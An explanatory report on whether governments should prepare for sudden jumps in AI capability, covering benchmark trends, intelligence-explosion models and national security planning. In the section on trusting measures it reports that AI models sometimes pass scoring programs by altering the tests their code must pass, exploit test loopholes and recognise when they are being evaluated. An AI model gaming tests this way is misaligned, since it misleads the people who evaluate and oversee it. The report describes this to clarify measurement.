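# Should governments prepare for rapid jumps in AI capability? The national security argument

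## What is the argument for preparing for rapid jumps in AI capability?

A capability jump is a large increase in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that happens faster than institutions can adapt. Some researchers, officials and AI companies argue that such a jump could change the economy and the balance of security between states before governments could react, so governments should start preparing before the evidence is complete. Others answer that progress is steadier than it looks, that its effects spread slowly, or that planning for a jump has its own dangers. The debate is liveliest in the United States, where most leading AI companies are based.

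On March 25, 2025, Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate's Armed Services Committee what the US government would do if, within a few years, a leading AI laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers on command, each as good as today's top 1%. Mitre directs work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a US policy research organisation. His example has clear military implications, because people who write software well can also find the flaws in other people's software, and a million of them could upset the balance between attack and defence in computer networks.

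Mitre did not predict that the announcement would come. He told the senators that the pace of development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI with human-level or better intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, was a matter of heated debate. He wanted them to plan for it anyway, because it was plausible and the consequences would be profound. In a recorded version of the testimony, he also asked officials to learn what the technology can currently do, since private companies are building it and the government is not, to experiment with it for military purposes, and to have plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control over an AI system or a Chinese lead that surprises Washington.

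RAND also works through questions of this kind in its Day After AGI exercises, in which players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and recommend a response. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one scenario in which players learned of a Chinese moonshot programme while a US company asked for government support, and found that they first had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Mitre's question raises the same difficulty, because a government that hears of a million artificial programmers needs a way to find out whether they exist.

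### Five premises and a conclusion

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AI capability may rise sharply within a few years.
2. Some of the new capabilities would bear on security, for instance by helping people break into computer networks or design biological weapons.
3. The effects could arrive quickly once the capabilities exist.
4. Institutions need longer to prepare than they would have warning.
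5. The possible losses are large and hard to reverse.

The conclusion is that preparation must begin before anyone can be certain that a jump is coming.

Premise 1 is only a claim about what may happen, and most defenders of the argument are careful not to claim more. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio concedes that research obstacles could delay AGI by many years or even decades. He then appeals to the precautionary principle, the rule that we should act against a plausible catastrophe before we have proof of it, and asks for serious effort "even if we think that the likelihood of catastrophes is small".

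Precaution alone doesn't settle when to prepare, though, because governments face many unlikely catastrophes and cannot prepare for all of them at once. If early preparation is necessary, it is because of premise 4. Let L be the lead time, the interval between a decision to prepare and the moment the preparation works. Let W be the warning time, the interval between the first credible sign of a capability and the moment it can do serious harm. A government that waits for the sign goes unprotected for L − W. With a lead time of three years and a warning time of six months, that is two and a half years. If L is no longer than W, waiting leaves no gap, and the case for starting early largely disappears, however terrible the danger.

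Supporters think L is long. Bengio expects the legal and institutional changes that would stop one person, company or government from abusing a superhuman AI to take years to develop and negotiate. Any treaty would also need a way to check compliance, and he wrote that no reliable method existed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. They allow that defence might keep pace with attack in cyber security, where both sides work mostly in software.

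W is harder to estimate. One official figure comes from a US executive order of June 2026, which encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is short compared with Bengio's years, but it is not the only warning, since test results on earlier models may give hints long before.

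Premises 1 and 3 are the most disputed. The dispute over premise 1 is about how sharp the rise will be, and especially whether AI systems that do AI research will speed up progress. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence for that as preliminary and sometimes mixed. On premise 3, they concede that even AI that outdid people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Mitre likewise conceded to the senators that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology has mattered more than being first to invent it.

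Few people in this debate deny premise 2, at least for cyber security. They disagree about the degree of harm in premise 5, with views ranging from serious but recoverable damage to human extinction. Premise 4 seems to get less argument than it deserves, given how much the conclusion depends on it.

Someone can also accept all five premises and still oppose a particular measure, because some preparations could make matters worse. Mitre warned that states might act pre-emptively on a mistaken belief that a rival was close to a breakthrough, and a highly public national programme to prepare for AGI could encourage that belief.

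### Four things that people call a jump

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts "a profound jump in capabilities" once AI systems start to improve themselves. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, three of the group's forecasters write that progress "will be continuous". These claims don't contradict each other, because "jump" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

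The most literal kind of jump is a break in the trend. For example, the best score on a test might rise by ten points a year for five years, and then a single new model might raise it by thirty points in a month. Nobody extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted the new one.

A steep but steady trend can seem just as abrupt to a slow-moving institution. Suppose AI systems can now do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. They would handle eight-hour tasks in one year, 64-hour tasks (about eight working days) in two, and 512-hour tasks (roughly three months of full-time work) in three. A legislature that spent the first two years drafting a law for systems that do one-hour tasks would pass it when systems could do 64-hour tasks.

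Steady improvement can also produce a sudden jump in capability, because some tasks are worth nothing until every part works. Suppose an attack on a computer network needs 20 steps in a row, with no second tries and with errors that are independent of each other. An AI system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the whole attack in about 12 percent of attempts (0.9 to the 20th power). At 95 percent per step, it succeeds in about 36 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent, in about 82 percent. A defender would therefore see attacks go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding after only modest progress in the reliability of single steps. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, so this shift would come at a lower level of skill.

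The last meaning is acceleration through feedback, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of this kind that packs years of advances into months or less, and contrast it with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years. Progress can accelerate in this way without a discontinuity, which is how the forecasters can expect both continuity and a profound jump.

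The argument for preparing needs only one of the four. Its premises compare the speed of AI progress with the speed of institutions, so even perfectly smooth progress satisfies them if it is fast enough. A critic who shows that AI has always improved along a regular line has therefore refuted only the trend break, not the other three. A large trend break on a chess test, for example, would not support the argument either, because premise 2 requires capabilities that bear on security.

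How a jump arises also affects how much warning governments get. If capability follows a steady trend, they can extrapolate it and prepare on a timetable. They can anticipate a threshold only if they know where it lies, which takes testing on realistic tasks. Feedback would show first inside the AI companies because, as Chan and colleagues point out, the companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else does. A true break in the trend comes without warning, so governments can prepare for it only through general readiness.

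### Capability, deployment and effect

A second confusion is between the dates when a capability exists, is deployed and affects society. A capability exists once some AI system can do a task in a test. It is deployed when people start using the system. It affects society when enough people have used the system, and changed enough of their habits around it, to alter prices, jobs or the outcome of a conflict. Premise 1 is about when the capability first exists, and premise 3 is about the time between then and its effect on society.

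In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the stages by which an AI method comes into use. His example starts with large language models, the method behind today's chatbots. Companies turn the method into a product, such as an editor that writes computer code. Early adopters then use the product to make simple apps for themselves. In the final stage, adaptation, software might become extremely personalised. He stresses that the gap between the first two stages is large, because a good test score does not show whether a product is useful.

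The effects of AI can also lag behind its capabilities or precede them. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Duncan Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a future in which capabilities freeze at their 2026 level. They still expect the world to go through an unprecedented transformation, as firms and governments spend years putting existing systems to work. Mitre told the senators that what nations believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology, so a rumour of a breakthrough might start an arms build-up before the capability exists.

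### Frontier models, AGI and two kinds of superintelligence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A frontier model from 2024 is ordinary by the end of 2026.

AGI broadly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but it has no agreed definition. Mitre requires human-level ability across "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota require it across most or all relevant cognitive capabilities. A system could meet the first definition years before the second, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster specifies the definition.

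Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the United States, the term has also had a much broader official meaning since September 29, 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in documents other than statutes, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the scope that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That law, the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which would include a program that suggests films.

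The label may spread beyond the government. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory, though The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) noted that a binding rule could be challenged on free-speech grounds. The spelling is a rough guide to the meaning. "Superintelligence" usually keeps the researchers' meaning, but "super intelligence" in a US document since September 2026 can refer to AI of any kind. The White House, for example, has applied the two-word term to America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services.

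### From Good's machine to the Senate

The oldest part of the argument is that AI could create a feedback loop by designing better AI. The British statistician Irving John Good described this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term still used today.

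Good hoped for an intelligence explosion, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared one. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. Bostrom was concerned mainly with humanity's survival, and less with rivalry between states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that rivalry central to "Situational Awareness", a series of essays published in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that automated research could then compress a decade of progress into a year or less, and that the US government would have to treat AI development as a contest with China.

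RAND set up its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond if AGI emerged, according to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. On March 26, 2025, the day after Mitre's testimony, Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials. In their report on the workshop, Cass-Beggs and da Mota described five possible courses for AI up to 2030, from a complete stall to exponential growth, and advised governments to prepare for the whole range.

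By September 2026 the argument had support inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, want the highest levels of government to treat preparing for an intelligence explosion as an urgent priority. They argue that officials must draw up measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking.

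Washington has taken up some of these ideas. On October 4, Trump announced a new body under the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In November, House members from both parties launched an AI safety caucus that is to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the caucus and a bill that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

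These steps don't show that officials accept all five premises. The June order is mainly about cyber security, and a caucus that responds to malfunctions acts only after they happen. Trahan's draft comes closest to the strong form of the argument because it deals directly with the feedback loop.

Three camps now dominate the discussion. The first expects an intelligence explosion soon. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that a loop of self-improvement would begin within 2 to 10 years, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November 2026 update, whose title places the explosion in 2027. The second camp, around Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, regards AI as a normal technology whose benefits and harms will build up gradually, as those of earlier inventions did. The third commits to neither forecast. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* starts from the view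 that nobody can know AI's exact course. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whichever course it takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

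## Have AI capabilities advanced in jumps or along steady trends?

The record of AI progress so far helps in judging Premise 1, that AI capability may rise sharply within a few years. Most of that record comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions or a collection of faulty programs to repair. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Each benchmark covers only a narrow band of difficulty, so almost every model fails at first, and a year or two later almost every new model gets close to full marks. As a result, no single benchmark can show a trend over many years. Researchers mainly get around this by converting results into a length of working time or by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

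### Time horizons

METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses working time. It pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security, and records how long the successful ones take. It then sets AI models the same tasks and fits a curve for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are numbers chosen to match the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 would complete 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take a person, and the model may need only a few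 minutes to do them.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. On that set, the horizon is about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The pace depends on where the trend line starts. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), every 130.8 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and every 88.6 days since 2024 (about 17-fold).

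METR corrected a statistical error in March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives the corrected doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158. It puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Many later models have no figure. METR says on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases.

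A new round of tests followed on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, especially where a computer can check the answer, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

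### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) scores 50 percent. The slope (α) is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can then do most of the others. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

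The formula doesn't use dates or computing power, yet the capability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the same approach on a more readable scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates the pace since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year. It also found that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, so the pace has changed at least once.

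Linear growth on this index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. The technology writer Naam gives a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success. Fourteen or fifteen points a year would then mean about three doublings, or one every four months, which is close to METR's corrected figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures lean towards tasks that a computer can grade.

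### Sudden scores on a steady trend

Epoch's index climbed at its usual pace in 2026, but scores on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, rose from almost zero to more than 60 percent. The benchmark, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored 0.5 percent when the foundation released the benchmark in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on July 24, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on September 3 with the foundation's standard software around the model.

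Percentages exaggerate the break because progress near zero barely shows. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are a better measure here because, under Epoch's formula, they grow by a constant factor when capability rises steadily. The odds implied by the ARC-AGI-3 scores rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks. Both rates are close to a tripling every month. Three scores cannot establish a trend, and the benchmark also rewards using fewer moves, so its score is not a pure success rate. Developers may also have trained for this sort of puzzle. Even so, the scores look much like steady progress along a steep S-curve.

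Models have improved in the same way on other tests, but more slowly. When researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65 percent and the best model scored 39 percent. About a year later, models had outscored the experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed similar cases and found that models repeatedly went from well below expert level to at or above it within one to two years.

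Small gains can also make an AI system suddenly able to complete tasks with many steps, as in the earlier example of a 20-step attack. The table below applies the same assumptions to an illustrative 32-step task. The error rate falls by about two thirds from each row to the next.

| Error rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.001% | 2 steps |
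| 10% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 3% | 38% | 23 steps |
| 1% | 72% | 69 steps |
| 0.3% | 91% | 231 steps |

The middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply, while the right-hand column roughly triples from row to row. The same improvement can therefore look like a sudden jump on a test with one fixed task and like smooth exponential growth on a chart of time horizons. A gain of two percentage points in reliability per step, from 97 to 99 percent, triples the length of task that a system can manage.

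### Emergent abilities

Researchers had a version of this argument earlier, about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One of their many examples was a test of short sums, on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at every size up to about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and then improved abruptly. If dangerous abilities arrived like this, developers could train a larger model without foreseeing that it would have them.

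Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates the jump. A five-digit answer to a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a model whose accuracy per digit improves smoothly will seem to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When they instead scored such answers by how close they were to the correct one, the improvement looked smooth. They found that over 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing or close to it. They also made ordinary image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

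The reply is convincing about what happens inside the models but less reassuring for a government, because in security the all-or-nothing metric is often the one that matters. An intruder who gets four digits of a five-digit code right is still locked out. Schaeffer and colleagues do offer a possible source of warning, since an evaluator who tracks accuracy per digit can see the jump coming. That works only if someone already knows the parts of the task and can score them separately, which is hard for a new kind of attack.

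### How often other technologies have jumped

Other technologies give a rough idea of how common jumps are. *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports on a search for jumps in 37 technological trends by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group measured each jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier pace, arrived in one step. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a hundred years, including the first nuclear weapons, which broke the trend in explosive power per kilogram, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was far larger than any earlier ship. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

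Those numbers probably overstate how often technologies jump, because the group looked for trends in which someone already suspected a jump. Several of the ten are very large structures, such as a pyramid and a bridge, that one rich patron could decide to build on a new scale. In AI, several companies are already spending as much as they can, so a leap of that kind seems less likely. Nuclear weapons are the more worrying precedent, because they came from a new physical principle and changed the balance between states within weeks of the first test.

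The argument for preparing also requires much less than a hundred-year jump. At 14 to 15 points a year, three years of progress in one step would add more than 40 points to Epoch's index, well over the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The study shows that large breaks are unusual but do happen, and it cannot rule out much smaller ones that would still catch a government unprepared.

### Might progress level off?

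A smooth trend can also slow. In the second International AI Safety Report, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the most detailed case for a plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-shaped curve, instead of METR's exponential one, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. For a typical model, the S-curve was off by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. The S-curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025.

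Ge and colleagues' explanation is that two technologies overlapped. The first is the base model, which improved for years as developers added data and computing power. The second is reasoning, in which developers train a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced it with o1-preview in September 2024. Ge and colleagues treat each technology as an S-curve and multiply the two together. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as a new curve takes over when an old one flattens, and that it levels off after the last one. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to do so in June 2026. On this account, exponential growth continues only if someone finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

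The comparison of errors shows less than it seems to, because it measures them in minutes. Missing GPT-5's horizon by half an hour therefore counts far more than missing GPT-2's horizon of a couple of seconds by a factor of ten. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison is unfair, that their model has more parameters, and that they tested it only on the data used to fit it. They meant to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

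Later results fit the simple S-curve poorly. This kind of curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. An inflection point in mid-2025, when the best models had time horizons of around 100 minutes on METR's original tasks, implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. Eight months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

The two-part version is harder to test, because its forecast hardly differs from METR's until July 2026. There has been little sign of a plateau since then. GPT-6 Astra kept Epoch's index on its trend in September, and METR still found exponential growth in some areas in its November tests. But five months is a short time, and METR has changed its tasks. The underlying point also still holds, because a run of past breakthroughs does not guarantee another. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) expect progress to continue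 and warn that any limitation measured on one model soon becomes outdated, but they too accept that the trend could stop.

### A possible bend upwards

In November 2026 METR also reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up, after its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's central finding that Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that the company's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR did not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

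Whether this counts as a jump or a steeper trend depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says that if only public models are counted, the view that Anthropic made a single step up with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace can be defended. The unreleased models that METR saw are inconsistent with that view and suggest a lasting increase in the pace of progress. An outside observer would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion from the public record, which is a problem for any government that relies on it.

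METR cautioned that its index favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would explain how its pace could double while the overall frontier advanced at roughly the same pace as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so few people can check the finding.

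### How far to trust the measures

METR's charts rest on few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The other 26 have estimated times. As a result, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes has a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks later with an estimated horizon of about 720 minutes, which is more than double the estimate for Opus 4.5 but still within that model's confidence interval. These data are too imprecise to distinguish a break in the trend from noise.

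The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the new set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

Human working time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from how difficulty was measured.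 This cannot explain the later growth from one hour to 12.

Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found the trend more robust than the individual time horizon estimates. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at one doubling every four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

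Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret. AI models sometimes satisfy a scoring program without doing the task, for instance by altering the test that their code is supposed to pass. Suppose a model completes 40 percent of eight-hour tasks without cheating and passes another 20 percent by cheating. If evaluators count the cheating as failure, its success rate is 40 percent and its horizon is below eight hours. If they count it as success, the rate is 60 percent and the horizon is above eight hours. If they exclude those attempts, the rate is 50 percent and the horizon is eight hours. METR changed or dropped some tasks in January because they were easy to cheat on. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests and to recognise when someone is testing them.

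A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most unsupervised work. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under that assumption, a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent success has a horizon of just under four hours at 80 percent and about ten minutes at 99 percent. A 50 percent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times, but it would not be enough for a hospital or a power company.

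Real work appears to be even harder for AI models. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's tasks, Naam found that models reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers. A specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. The rest of the gap probably reflects vague goals, awkward software and other difficulties that benchmarks leave out.

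AI agents, systems that act on their own, are also getting better at real work, though unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

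Naam disputes that real-world performance is keeping up with the benchmarks. He finds that, at 80 percent success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict, so the gap is widening. How much this matters for preparation depends on how fast the real-world horizon grows. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the real-world horizon would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months if it doubled every four months, or in almost three years if it doubled every seven.

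## Could AI systems that do AI research make progress suddenly faster?

METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up, possibly because AI systems are starting to accelerate AI research. If they are, past trends may be a poor guide to future progress, because each new system would help to produce the next one sooner. Chan and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, explain how this could lead to an intelligence explosion and how strong the evidence is.

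The argument for a sudden speed-up is mainly about software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and training methods behind an AI system. A company can use a better system in its own research almost immediately, but better chips take years to manufacture and install. Software improvements could therefore speed up further research much sooner than better chips could.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has an AI system that can do everything its human researchers do. The company runs many copies of it on the chips it already owns. The copies look for better software and find a way to run the system with half the computing power. The company can now run twice as many copies on the same chips to look for the next improvement. Other discoveries make the next system more capable, which also lets it do more research.

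The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that a system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies currently employ.

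Better software would then enlarge that workforce. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, although part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware.

### When the loop speeds progress up

The loop accelerates only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues describe this with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

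dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is the amount of research labour. λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour adds only about 41 percent, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software quality:

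(dA/dt) / A = E^λ / A^β

With only human researchers, A^β keeps growing as software improves, so a company has to keep hiring just to maintain the same growth rate. Full automation changes this, because better software also provides more labour. Chan and colleagues assume that labour is proportional to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives

(dA/dt) / A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

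The growth rate now rises with A whenever r = λ/β is greater than 1. Chan and colleagues call r the returns to research effort. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays the same, and if r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

Assuming that E is proportional to A is natural for improvements that reduce the computing power a system needs, since halving the computing power per copy doubles the number of copies. The assumption is harder to justify for improvements that make a system more capable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable system is worth. Chan and colleagues themselves call this part of the assumption potentially questionable.

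In the central example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The first doubling is set at 4.5 months, roughly the time better software now takes to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Progress that would take a year at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

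A smaller λ reverses the result. If λ is 0.8 and β stays the same, r is about 0.79, and each doubling takes about 16 percent longer than the last. The table compares the two cases with one in which r is exactly 1.

| Months needed for | r ≈ 1.39 | r = 1 | r ≈ 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 3rd doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 6th doubling | 1.2 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
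| 9th doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| All nine doublings | 17 | 41 | 78 |

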